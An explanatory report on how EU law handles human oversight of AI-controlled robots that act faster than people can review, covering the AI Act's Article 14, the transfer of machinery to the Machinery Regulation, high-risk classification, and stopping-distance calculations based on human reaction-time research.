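# Human oversight requirements for robots that act faster than people can review

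## What oversight rules ask of people, and how fast robots act

Human oversight rules require that a person be able to follow what an automated system is doing and step in when it goes wrong. They are hard to apply to robots, which act much faster than anybody can check. On a packing line, for example, a robot arm's controller, a trained neural network, turns camera images and joint readings into 50 movement commands a second. A worker stands within the arm's reach and sorts what it hands over, while a supervisor watches them both from a few metres away, next to a stop button. Over an eight-hour shift the controller issues about 1.4 million commands, and the supervisor approves none of them. Checking every command, at one second each, would take fifty minutes for each minute of the arm's motion.

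In the European Union, *Article 14* of the AI Act requires that a person be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use and, among other things, stop it. High-risk systems are the classes of system on which the Act places its strict requirements, and the oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Not every robot counts as high-risk, but if the packing-line arm does, the company that sells it with its trained network is the provider and the packing firm is the deployer. The provider has to design the arm so that somebody can oversee it, and the deployer has to give that job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. At the end of 2026 these duties do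 not yet apply; they start in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, diplomats, campaigners and military lawyers use the phrase "meaningful human control" for a proposed standard under which people keep real control over the use of force. The standard does not bind civilian robots, but it is worth knowing, partly because the debates about weapons and civilian robots share a vocabulary. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have an especially long history in the weapons debate, where the difference between them bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful.

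### What a robot does in 20 milliseconds

A controller repeatedly takes in sensor readings, computes a command and sends it towards the motors. Each repetition is a control cycle, and engineers give the rate in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. At 50 Hz, a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels one centimetre in that time.

A reviewer would learn little from a single command, even with unlimited time. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller built at the chip company NVIDIA for a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. Each command is a list of target angles for those joints, which doesn't show whether the robot is reaching for a box or for somebody's arm. Any danger comes from the movement that a long run of commands produces.

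Current robots divide the work among layers that run at different speeds. At the top, a task planner picks the next step, such as opening a fridge door. A learned movement controller turns that step and the camera images into joint targets, and motor control drives the joints towards them. Two models from 2026 give an idea of the rates. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables on several kinds of robot. Helix 02 controls the whole body of a humanoid, and its rates come from manufacturer Figure's own announcement, *Introducing Helix 02*.

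| Layer | π0.7 | Helix 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | new target images at each new step, and at least every 4 seconds | rate not stated |
| Learned movement controller | 50 Hz on most robots, 20 Hz on one heavier pair of arms | 200 Hz |
| Motor control | simple feedback controller, rate not stated | 1,000 Hz |

The top figure in the Helix 02 column is missing. The nearest guide is the model's 2025 predecessor, whose scene and language layer ran at 7 to 9 Hz, according to Figure's *Helix*. The motor rate of π0.7 is also missing. For comparison, the NVIDIA humanoid's is 500 Hz.

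The layers differ in how much of their output a person could follow. In its main demonstration, Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, and Figure counts 61 separate actions in that run. At the stated rates, the run also contains 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 rounds of motor commands, which are too many for anyone to follow. A person could keep up with the 61 actions, which come about one every four seconds, but approving each of them would be tedious and would slow the robot down.

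The command rate also overstates how quickly a robot reacts to its surroundings. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) calls the frequency of output and the frequency of control "two totally different concepts". (VLAs are vision-language-action models, such as π0.7, which turn images and instructions into movement.) Control at a given frequency requires a bounded time from stimulus to reaction, which a steady stream of commands doesn't guarantee. π0.7 computes 50 commands ahead, carries out 15 or 25 of them, and then computes a new batch from newer images. It therefore updates its commands from new images every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on a 50 Hz robot, and every 0.75 or 1.25 seconds on the 20 Hz arms. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports a similar gap for Google DeepMind's robot model, with an effective command rate of 50 Hz but a delay of about 250 milliseconds between a camera image and the resulting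 batch of commands. That delay is in the same range as a simple human reaction.

Counting the commands sent to a robot's motors can also overstate how often it makes a new decision. In the system that Luo and colleagues built, the network computes 50 commands a second, while a separate program sends the latest one to the motors 500 times a second. About nine in ten transmissions therefore repeat a command the motors already have.

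A person cannot approve each command at 20 Hz or at 1,000 Hz. But the command rate does not determine whether a person can intervene before somebody gets hurt. That depends on longer intervals, such as the time the supervisor needs to notice the fault and the time the robot needs to brake, and on how the intervention reaches the motors. If the supervisor tries to correct a π0.7 robot with a new instruction, the instruction takes effect only with the next batch of commands, so it may have to wait for 25 commands to run out and then for the model to compute. Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with computing delays of up to 240 milliseconds. On a 50 Hz robot, the worst case under those assumptions is about three quarters of a second after the instruction arrives. A stop button wired to bypass the model avoids that wait.

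### Approving, watching and commanding

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines that distinguish three arrangements between a person and an AI system: in the loop, on the loop and in command. The names are still in use, although writers define them slightly differently.

A person **in the loop** approves or rejects each action before the robot carries it out. Under Baum and Laux's causal definition, the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. They call such a person a gate, and someone who approves every action out of habit is still a gate if the robot cannot proceed without the approval. The expert group's definition was looser: a capability for human intervention in every decision cycle. The group conceded that in many cases this is neither possible nor necessarily desirable, according to Kramer Levin's *European Commission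 Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary. If the decision cycle is the control cycle, both definitions require something no person can do.

A person **on the loop** watches while the robot acts by default, and can intervene. Baum and Laux call this person, the supervisor at the stop button, a switch. They put the border between gate and switch at the step from level 5 to level 6 of an older ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. That step is small on the scale, but it reverses the effect of human silence, because the robot now carries on when the person looks away instead of standing still.

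Baum and Laux hold that a supervisor who watches attentively all day and never presses the button is still doing something, even though every output would have been the same without them, because they would have prevented a defective one. That seems right, but it holds only where the supervisor could have acted in time. If a robot arm can strike a worker faster than anyone can press the button, watching can't prevent that accident. Baum and Laux themselves treat the position on the loop as insufficient for oversight in the legal sense, which also requires preparedness and a real capacity to intervene.

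A person **in command** decides whether and how the system is used. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), which covers robots and other AI in power grids, water supply and similar infrastructure, describes this person as a policy-maker who sets the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the machine must hand a matter over. On the packing line, this could be a plant manager who allows the arm to lift boxes of up to five kilograms, makes it run slowly whenever the worker is within reach, and forbids its use on shifts without a supervisor. The person in command does not have to make any of these decisions at the robot's speed.

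Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth arrangement, out of the loop, for tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow to act. They read the AI Act as allowing fully automated operation, provided that people can oversee the system as a whole. This is not obviously a separate arrangement, though, because their fully automated systems still run within safety constraints and fallback mechanisms that somebody defined beforehand. A person still seems to be in command, but acts earlier and less directly.

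One robot can combine several oversight arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes automatically in an emergency. π0.7 allows a similar mix, because a human coach can replace the automatic planner and supply step-by-step instructions. If the operator makes the robot wait for each instruction, the coach is a gate for "open the fridge door" but at most a switch for the thousands of commands that move the arm to the handle. Calling a robot "human in the loop" therefore means little unless we know which of its decisions involve the person.

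### Whether oversight is possible without per-action review

People cannot review every action of the robots described here, at least not at the level of each command. If oversight requires that review, no fast robot can be overseen, and a high-risk one could never lawfully reach the EU market. The alternative is for people to oversee the robot's tasks, limits and stopping instead of individual commands.

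The text of the law better supports the second reading. Article 14 requires human approval before action only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data. As a rule, two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers evidently could have required approval of every action by robots too, but they did not.

Emergency braking shows what the changed object of oversight could look like. The car brakes too quickly for anyone to correct it in the moment, but Baum and Laux observe that a person may be able to set its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand. They call this anticipatory involvement, and they require that the person can inspect how the system behaves in operation and revise the setting. Without that ability, the setting is just an ordinary design choice. The NVIDIA humanoid is a borderline case by this test. Its automatic watchdog stops the robot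 at once if any joint moves faster than a preset threshold. If the people responsible for the robot can review the threshold after a near miss and change it for their own site, they exercise a kind of oversight that works at the robot's speed; otherwise, the watchdog is only a safety feature.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that limits set in advance are compatible with Article 14, and matches them to the abilities that the article requires supervisors to have. It presents these limits as a complement to live supervision where live supervision alone is not effective enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), published six months earlier, is more sceptical about how far such limits can satisfy the law. It argues that Article 14 rests on the naive assumptions that an overseer can make sense of the system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions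 is technically feasible.

Both papers are mainly about software agents, and the sceptical argument applies only partly to robots. A robot arm is often easier to halt than a program that has spread its work across other people's servers, although a two-legged robot may fall over when its motors cut out. Real-time legibility is partial, because the supervisor can see where the arm is going but not why. Robots do worse on reversal, since nobody can undo a crushed hand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that reviewing a software agent's actions afterwards is not enough when their irreversible results would leave an unacceptable risk, and this applies with more force to robots. The paper also discusses a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

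The supervisor on the packing line could end up in that position. Approving none of the 1.4 million commands probably does not in itself breach Article 14. But if the arm can injure the worker before pressing the button takes effect, protection against that injury has to come from limits that people set before the shift began.

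## Working out which law applies to a robot

Article 14 will probably never apply directly to the packing-line arm. The arm is machinery, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where the oversight duty does not apply directly. They intend the duty to return through machinery law by August 2028. A surgical robot stays under Article 14 itself, and many factory robots will fall under neither version. To find out where a robot stands, its maker has to answer six questions in order:

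1. Is the robot for military or civilian use?
2. Does it fall under a product law in Section A or in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I?
3. Is the AI system a safety component of the robot, or a regulated product in its own right?
4. Does that product need a third-party assessment before sale?
5. Does Annex III of the AI Act list the use?
6. From what date do the resulting duties apply?

Questions 2 to 4 cover the product route to high-risk status, under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Question 5 covers a separate route, under Article 6(2), and either route is enough. The questions apply to each AI system separately, so an arm's movement controller and its camera-based person detector can end up in different classes.

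The main aid is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, two months before the amendment. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission announced a final version for the end of 2026. None had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding. The draft's introduction notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

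### Military and police robots

The AI Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a manufacturer sells the same four-legged robot to armies and construction companies, the Act still applies to the civilian sales.

The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes weapons and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The exclusion depends on design, so an ordinary factory arm in an army workshop is still covered. A police robot can fall outside the Machinery Regulation but under the AI Act, which has no general exemption for the police and lists several police uses in Annex III. Neither law requires human oversight of a purpose-built military robot, so any such requirement has to come from the law of armed conflict or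 a government's own policy.

### Section A, Section B and the change of July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product-safety laws in two sections. A high-risk AI system in a Section A product, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy, has to meet the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and its requirements can apply to them only through the law of their own sector.

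The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I on 27 July 2026. For an AI system that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, the AI Act now provides the classification rule, a rule on testing in real conditions and a set of closing provisions. Article 14, on human oversight, does not apply, and neither does Article 26, which would have required the packing firm to choose a competent and trained supervisor.

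In return, the Commission must add requirements for such systems to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which contains binding detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a power given by an EU law. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028.

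Article 26 is not on that list. The maker will have to build an arm that people can oversee, but the mandate doesn't oblige the Commission to make the packing firm put a trained person in charge of it. A duty on the firm to do so would have to come from workplace safety law. The Machinery Regulation lets member states protect workers who use machinery, as long as they don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

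The Commission had published no draft of the delegated act by early December 2026. Work on it had begun by August, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), an article from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Parliament and the Council will have two months to object, which they can extend to four, so the Commission would have to send them the act by the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

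In the meantime, ordinary machinery law governs these systems. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 19 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation replaces it the next day. The regulation already contains rules on stopping, on supervising self-driving mobile machines, and on control systems whose behaviour evolves. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, stresses that the existing safety requirements still apply in full while the AI-specific ones are missing.

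Manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. So far this helps little with oversight. Only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

### When a controller counts as a safety component

Under the amended definition, an AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure endangers people or property. It fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The maker decides the intended purpose through the instructions, technical documentation and advertising, but has much less control over what happens when the system fails.

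Under the new paragraph 1a of Article 6, an AI system that serves only non-safety purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance is not a safety component. The new paragraph 1b overrides this wherever a failure of the system would endanger health and safety. A learned controller that can swing a loaded gripper into a worker's head is therefore a safety component, even if the robot's maker argues that it merely automates packing.

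The European Commission had already reached this result in its draft. One example is an AI system that times lift doors. The provider may intend only efficient operation, but a malfunction could injure a passenger. Another is a crop sprayer that aims chemicals without accounting for people nearby. The draft also counts timing and latency errors as malfunctions, which matters for robots whose commands may be based on images half a second old. The danger has to be more than theoretical.

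The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act does. Its definition covers only parts that are sold separately and that the machine can work without. A movement controller would not meet that definition, but the Commission treats the AI Act's definition as the only relevant one at this step.

The answer is less clear when a separate device protects people from the controller's mistakes. Suppose a conventional laser scanner slows or stops the arm whenever somebody comes close. Under the draft, a failure is judged in the context of the whole product. In the draft's gas appliance example, an AI system that optimises combustion counts if the appliance's design allows a failure of that system to cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. By analogy, a controller should not count if the scanner stops the arm in time whatever the controller does.

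That is a factual claim about the particular machine, and the maker has to be able to prove it. A floor scanner doesn't protect anyone from a box the arm throws. On the packing line, the scanner can't stop the arm whenever a person is near, because the worker's job is to stand there. The protection would have to come from limits on speed and force that hold even when the controller malfunctions.

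### Whether the machine needs a third-party assessment

A safety component is high-risk under the product route only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which a notified body (an independent organisation authorised for the purpose) checks the product before sale. For machinery, this depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which has two parts. Makers of products in Part A must always use a notified body. Makers of products in Part B may do the assessment themselves, but only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Products not listed in either part do not need a third-party assessment.

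The Commission's draft counts products in both parts as meeting the condition, even though makers of Part B products can avoid the notified body. The July regulation lends this reading some support. In recital 20, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, the European Parliament and Council confirm that makers of Section A products keep any option of self-assessment even if the product contains a high-risk AI system. This confirmation would be unnecessary if having that option prevented the system from being high-risk.

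Neither part lists industrial robots as such, but two entries in Part A, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and rely on machine learning "ensuring safety functions". Item 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, but only with respect to those systems.

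For most learned controllers, the outcome depends on the words "ensuring safety functions". Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety function serves to carry out a protective measure. A controller that packs boxes doesn't do that, even if its failure would be dangerous. Article 6(1b) makes the controller a safety component, but using it does not require the arm to have a third-party assessment, so the controller is not high-risk under the product route. The result is different if the maker relies on the controller itself to keep the arm away from people.

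The meaning of "self-evolving" is less settled. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that most neural networks learn during training and then run with fixed parameters, and only a small share keep learning in operation. If the two entries cover only networks that learn in operation, hardly any current machine falls under them. Intertek favours what it calls a capability-based interpretation, in which the time of learning is not the main criterion. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, an engineering reference, treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning for safety functions as distinct properties. On that view, a safety model whose parameters are fixed after training uses machine learning but may not be self-evolving.

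The wording favours the narrow reading. "Self-evolving" is an odd description of a network that someone else trained and then froze. Another passage of the regulation, quoted by IBF Solutions, concerns hazards that arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model's behaviour doesn't evolve. The purpose of the entries supports the broader reading, because nobody can fully predict how even a frozen network trained to detect people will treat an unfamiliar image. A model that its maker retrains every few months and sends out as an update falls somewhere in between, because its behaviour evolves but only through the maker's changes.

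Several industry associations said the question was unresolved and asked the Commission to postpone both entries by at least two years. The ETUC opposed the delay, and by March 2026 the associations had dropped that part of their request. The entries take effect on 20 January 2027, with their meaning still unclear. A maker whose robot depends on a frozen network to protect people would be wise to involve a notified body anyway, because an unnecessary assessment is likely to cost less than withdrawing robots already sold.

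### Whether Annex III still brings Article 14 to a machine

Annex III lists uses rather than products. These uses include remote biometric identification, the management of workers, parts of law enforcement, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. In a note for the law firm Taylor Wessing, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise machine makers to check their machines' uses against this list early, in addition to applying the safety-component test.

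Article 14 can still apply to a machine through Annex III. Article 2(2) of the AI Act, which exempts Section B products from most of the Act, applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). A warehouse robot that times each worker and assigns tasks based on the results is high-risk under Article 6(2). It is therefore subject to the full duties, including the deployer's, and these start eight months earlier than on the product route.

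The oversight requirements apply to the AI system that manages the workers, but not necessarily to the one that steers the robot. If the two are separate, a person must be able to oversee the allocation of tasks, which is slow enough to review, while the robot's movement stays under machinery law. A waterworks patrol robot that shuts a valve when it detects dangerous pressure is a harder case, because the fast action is itself the listed use and Article 14 applies to it directly.

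A single system can also meet both tests, for example if one network detects people for the safe stop and records how fast they work. For Section A products, lawmakers dealt with this overlap by telling the provider which assessment procedure to follow, but they wrote no such rule for Section B. Read literally, Article 2(2) could then exempt the whole system from Article 14. Recital 42 also refers to limiting the Act's application to "those machines" in general.

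Article 2(2) is better read as limiting only the consequences of the product route. Otherwise a maker could escape its duties towards monitored workers by adding a safety function to the monitoring system. Until a court decides, makers can avoid the problem by keeping the monitoring and safety functions in separate systems.

### When the duties start

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to Section B |
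| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit for Section A products |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Section A products; the delegated act on machinery must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were already on the market |

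Under the AI Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a robot before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. It is unclear whether putting a newly trained network in unchanged hardware counts as a significant change, and makers of learned controllers will face that question with almost every update. For machinery on the product route, the delegated act will have to specify whether a similar exemption applies.

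### Four robots

The table applies the questions to four civilian robots. The fourth is the warehouse robot that times workers.

| Robot | Section | Safety component | Third-party assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm with learned controller and separate certified scanner | B | Controller counts if its failure can hurt someone despite the scanner | Not on account of the controller | Not high-risk; Machinery Regulation only |
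| Same arm, but AI vision triggers the safe stop | B | Yes | Yes if the vision system is sold separately or self-evolving; unclear if built in and frozen | If high-risk, delegated act by 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot whose AI guides the instruments | A | Yes | Yes | Article 14 directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot that times workers and allocates tasks | B | Not decisive | Not decisive | Article 14 directly from 2 December 2027, for the allocation of tasks |

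The first arm is the packing-line arm with a conventional safety scanner added. Its controller issues 1.4 million commands a shift beside a worker, but is probably not a high-risk AI system. The scanner needs its own assessment as a protective device, but it contains no AI. Since the delegated act will cover only high-risk systems, its version of Article 14 won't apply to this controller either. The maker still has to meet the general requirements of the Machinery Regulation.

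AI vision that stops the second arm clearly fulfils a safety function. The Commission's draft gives almost exactly this example, a computer vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Strangely, whether such a system meets the third-party condition can depend on whether it is sold separately. Part B of the machinery list includes protective devices that detect the presence of persons, so a vision system sold separately meets the condition whether or not it is self-evolving. If the arm's maker builds the same camera and frozen network into the arm, only item 6 could apply, and the narrow reading of "self-evolving" would exclude the system.

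The surgical robot is simpler to classify. The law on medical devices remains in Section A, and a robot that operates on patients needs a notified body anyway. The AI Act duties that apply to it could still change, because the July regulation allows the Commission to limit individual duties, including Article 14, where a Section A law already provides equivalent protection.

### Whether the move weakened protection

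Trade unions and digital-rights groups objected to the transfer of machinery. The ETUC gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC fears a gap in protection until August 2028, weaker versions of the AI Act's safeguards after that, and a narrower definition of "safety component". It adds that standards can help fill the gap until then but cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

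In recital 42, the lawmakers argue that applying both laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps, and that the machinery sector is specific enough to justify its own rules. They require protection consistent with the AI Act, and they set the deadline of 2 August 2028 expressly to avoid a legal gap.

The reply is largely convincing on timing. Section A products also have to wait until August 2028, so the delay comes from the general postponement and not from the transfer. But Section A duties start automatically on that date, whereas the duties for machinery depend on the Commission finishing a delegated act. If that act is late, the gap that the ETUC fears will open.

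The forklift brake would still count as a safety component under the new definition, since its whole purpose is to prevent collisions. The third-party assessment condition is more likely to exclude it. If the braking network is frozen and built into the truck, its status depends on the same unsettled wording as that of the vision system in the second arm.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), a statement from a European network of digital-rights groups, raises a different objection. EDRi argues that machinery law may deal with physical safety but was not designed for AI that sets the pace of work, monitors workers or limits their ability to challenge decisions. Recital 42 does not really resolve this, because the delegated act can only add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation, while Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. Annex III partly closes the gap by listing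 the monitoring of workers and the allocation of tasks according to their behaviour. The list probably does not cover a robot that simply works so fast that people have to hurry to keep up.

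## Calculating whether a person could intervene in time

Whichever law covers the packing-line arm, someone has to calculate whether the supervisor's stop button can protect the worker. That depends on how far away the worker is and how far the arm travels after a fault starts before it stops. The calculation is short, but it depends on the supervisor's reaction time, which varies widely.

### From the start of a fault to standstill

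Intervention time runs from the start of a fault until the robot begins to brake in response to a person's action. It includes the time the supervisor takes to notice that the arm is moving wrongly, decide to stop it, and reach for and press the button, plus the brief delay before the signal reaches the brakes.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, split the human share in the same way. They put perception at 50 to 200 milliseconds in typical conditions, and longer if the arm is hard to see. For the hand they used Fitts' law, a rule about aimed movements:

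movement time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If the supervisor's hand is 30 centimetres from a button 4 centimetres wide, the logarithm is 3 and the movement takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds.

The supervisor's decision to stop the robot is harder to model. Helander and colleagues treat it as a threshold for how alarming a movement must look before the supervisor acts. A high threshold avoids needless stops but lets some real faults through. They warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can push the threshold too high. Formulas for stopping distance don't cover cases where the supervisor sees the movement but doesn't act because it looks normal.

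While the supervisor reacts, the robot keeps moving. If it holds its speed until the brakes engage and then slows down evenly, then

distance travelled = v × T + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, T the intervention time and a the deceleration.

If the packing-line arm moves at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and an intervention takes 1.1 seconds, the arm travels 1.65 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.225 metres while braking, 1.875 metres in total. The 1.1 seconds could consist of 0.5 to notice, 0.2 to decide, 0.3 to reach and press, and 0.1 for the signal. These values are assumed, not measured. At 50 commands a second, the arm's controller issues 55 commands before braking starts. The worker stands within the arm's reach, so the arm would stop too late.

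An automatic stop with an intervention time of 0.2 seconds (counted here from the fault to the start of braking) needs only 0.525 metres. The whole difference is in the distance travelled before braking starts. Better brakes would hardly help the supervisor, since the robot would travel 1.65 metres even with a perfect brake. Lowering the speed to 0.25 metres per second helps a great deal, reducing the supervisor's stopping distance to about 0.28 metres.

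Anyone designing the workplace will usually know the clearance, d, and want the highest safe speed. Solving the formula for v gives

v = a × (√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

With 0.5 metres of clearance and the same assumptions, a person can protect the worker only if the arm moves no faster than about 0.44 metres per second, while the automatic stop can do so at up to about 1.45 metres per second. The formula also gives the time available at a known speed v, which is d/v − v/(2a). This is 0.18 seconds when the arm is at full speed and half a metre from the worker.

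These results are somewhat optimistic, because a faulty controller may speed the arm up while the supervisor is still reacting, and the worker may step towards it. Robot makers publish stopping times and distances, so the deceleration need not be a guess, but there is no equivalent data sheet for the supervisor's reaction time. Epson's *Appendix B*, for example, charts stopping times and distances at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of the robot's speed, with different payloads and arm extensions. The maker should use the figures for the heaviest box and the longest reach that the line allows.

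### Reactions of people who expect a signal

Laboratory tests in which people only wait for a signal and respond to it give a lower limit for human reaction time. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,469 adults, who pressed a mouse button each time a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, at intervals of one to two seconds. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. Age made little difference, about half a millisecond per year. The packing line allows 0.18 seconds (180 milliseconds), which is less than this average, so training would not make the supervisor fast enough.

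Helander and colleagues ran a pilot test with a real robot arm. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched the arm move back and forth 20 to 30 times per trial and hit a palm button whenever it went past its usual end point, which happened three times per trial. They took about 400 milliseconds to respond when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and about 250 milliseconds at 45 centimetres per second, probably because a fast overrun is easier to see. The men knew what kind of fault to expect and had practised stopping it.

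Part of the time a person needs to intervene is spent moving a hand to the stop button. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured this part separately at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Twelve young men held a teach pendant, the hand-held control a technician uses to program a robot, and watched an industrial robot for erratic movements. When they saw one, they lifted their fingers from a touch pad and pressed the stop button on the pendant. This movement took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's position and size. That is a best case, because the men were already holding the pendant.

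Drivers who are ready to act are somewhat slower than this. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten people took an average of 0.76 seconds to brake after the brake lights of the car ahead came on. One in twenty responses took longer than 1.03 seconds, and the slowest took 1.49. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of reports on self-driving test cars in California, gives average reaction times of 0.83 seconds for 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds for 487 at Mercedes-Benz. These times were measured from when the car alerted its test driver, so they exclude the time needed to notice a fault without help. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the average, which suggests that some responses were much slower.

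### Reactions of people taken by surprise

A supervisor on a packing line may watch for months without seeing a dangerous fault. Evidence about how quickly people react when surprised is therefore more relevant, but there is less of it for robots. In the most useful experiment, from Japan, Sugimoto and colleagues (1984) asked people to press a button that should have made a robot rise, but the robot moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to react, and 1.42 seconds at two standard deviations above the average. Helander and Karwan (1987) add in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* that there were only eleven participants, seven of them male students, and that participants stopped the robot by releasing the button they were already pressing. A supervisor who has to reach for a button would need longer.

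Workplace conditions also affect whether a person can intervene in time. In *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989), nine people monitored a robot while doing another task. The robot travelled further before they stopped it when the other task was demanding, the light was dim, or the robot's unexpected movement began at the edge of their field of view. Increasing the light above 100 lux made no difference.

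Recent robot research has mostly addressed other questions. In *CALM* (2026), people also press a button to stop an approaching robot, but they press it when the robot is as close as they want it to be. This measures comfort and provides little evidence about how people react to a fault. Research on drivers is the best source of data on how larger numbers of people react when surprised.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) cites a German review of 160 sources, which found that drivers who strongly expected to brake reacted in about 0.7 seconds and surprised drivers in 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. The 1.1 seconds assumed for the packing line is therefore near the fast end of the range for surprised drivers.

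In a simulator experiment, 32 drivers first covered almost nine kilometres with an automated system that worked perfectly. The car then drifted over the centre line in a bend, towards an oncoming vehicle. None of the drivers who had left the system on stayed in their lane, and their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. They were young, undistracted and looking at the road. In a second test, the car braked for no reason, and drivers could override it only by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five of the 32 failed to do so, although half of the group had received written instructions on how the system worked. A red stop button is easier to understand, but the result is a concern for robots whose correct emergency response is something other than stopping.

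People also react more slowly when they have more time. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made simulated cars drift out of their lane at different rates without warning. For each additional second before the car would leave the lane, drivers reacted about 0.64 seconds later, so the safety margin grew by only 0.36 seconds. The men in the pilot test by Helander and colleagues likewise took longer when the arm moved more slowly. Slowing a robot down still helps, but a calculation with a fixed T overstates how much.

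Mole and colleagues attribute about 61 per cent of the variation to differences between one person's own responses, and about 35 per cent to differences between people. If that holds for robots, a firm can't solve the problem by hiring supervisors with quick reactions, since the same supervisor's speed will vary from one occasion to the next. But the sample was small, and the drivers knew that faults were coming.

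The broadest recent overview of how drivers take over from automated cars is *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the research literature, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases reported by manufacturers. The distributions are skewed, as many drivers took over quickly and a few took far longer. Liang and colleagues conclude that designing for the average puts slower drivers at risk, and that the seven seconds commonly allowed in experiments may not be enough.

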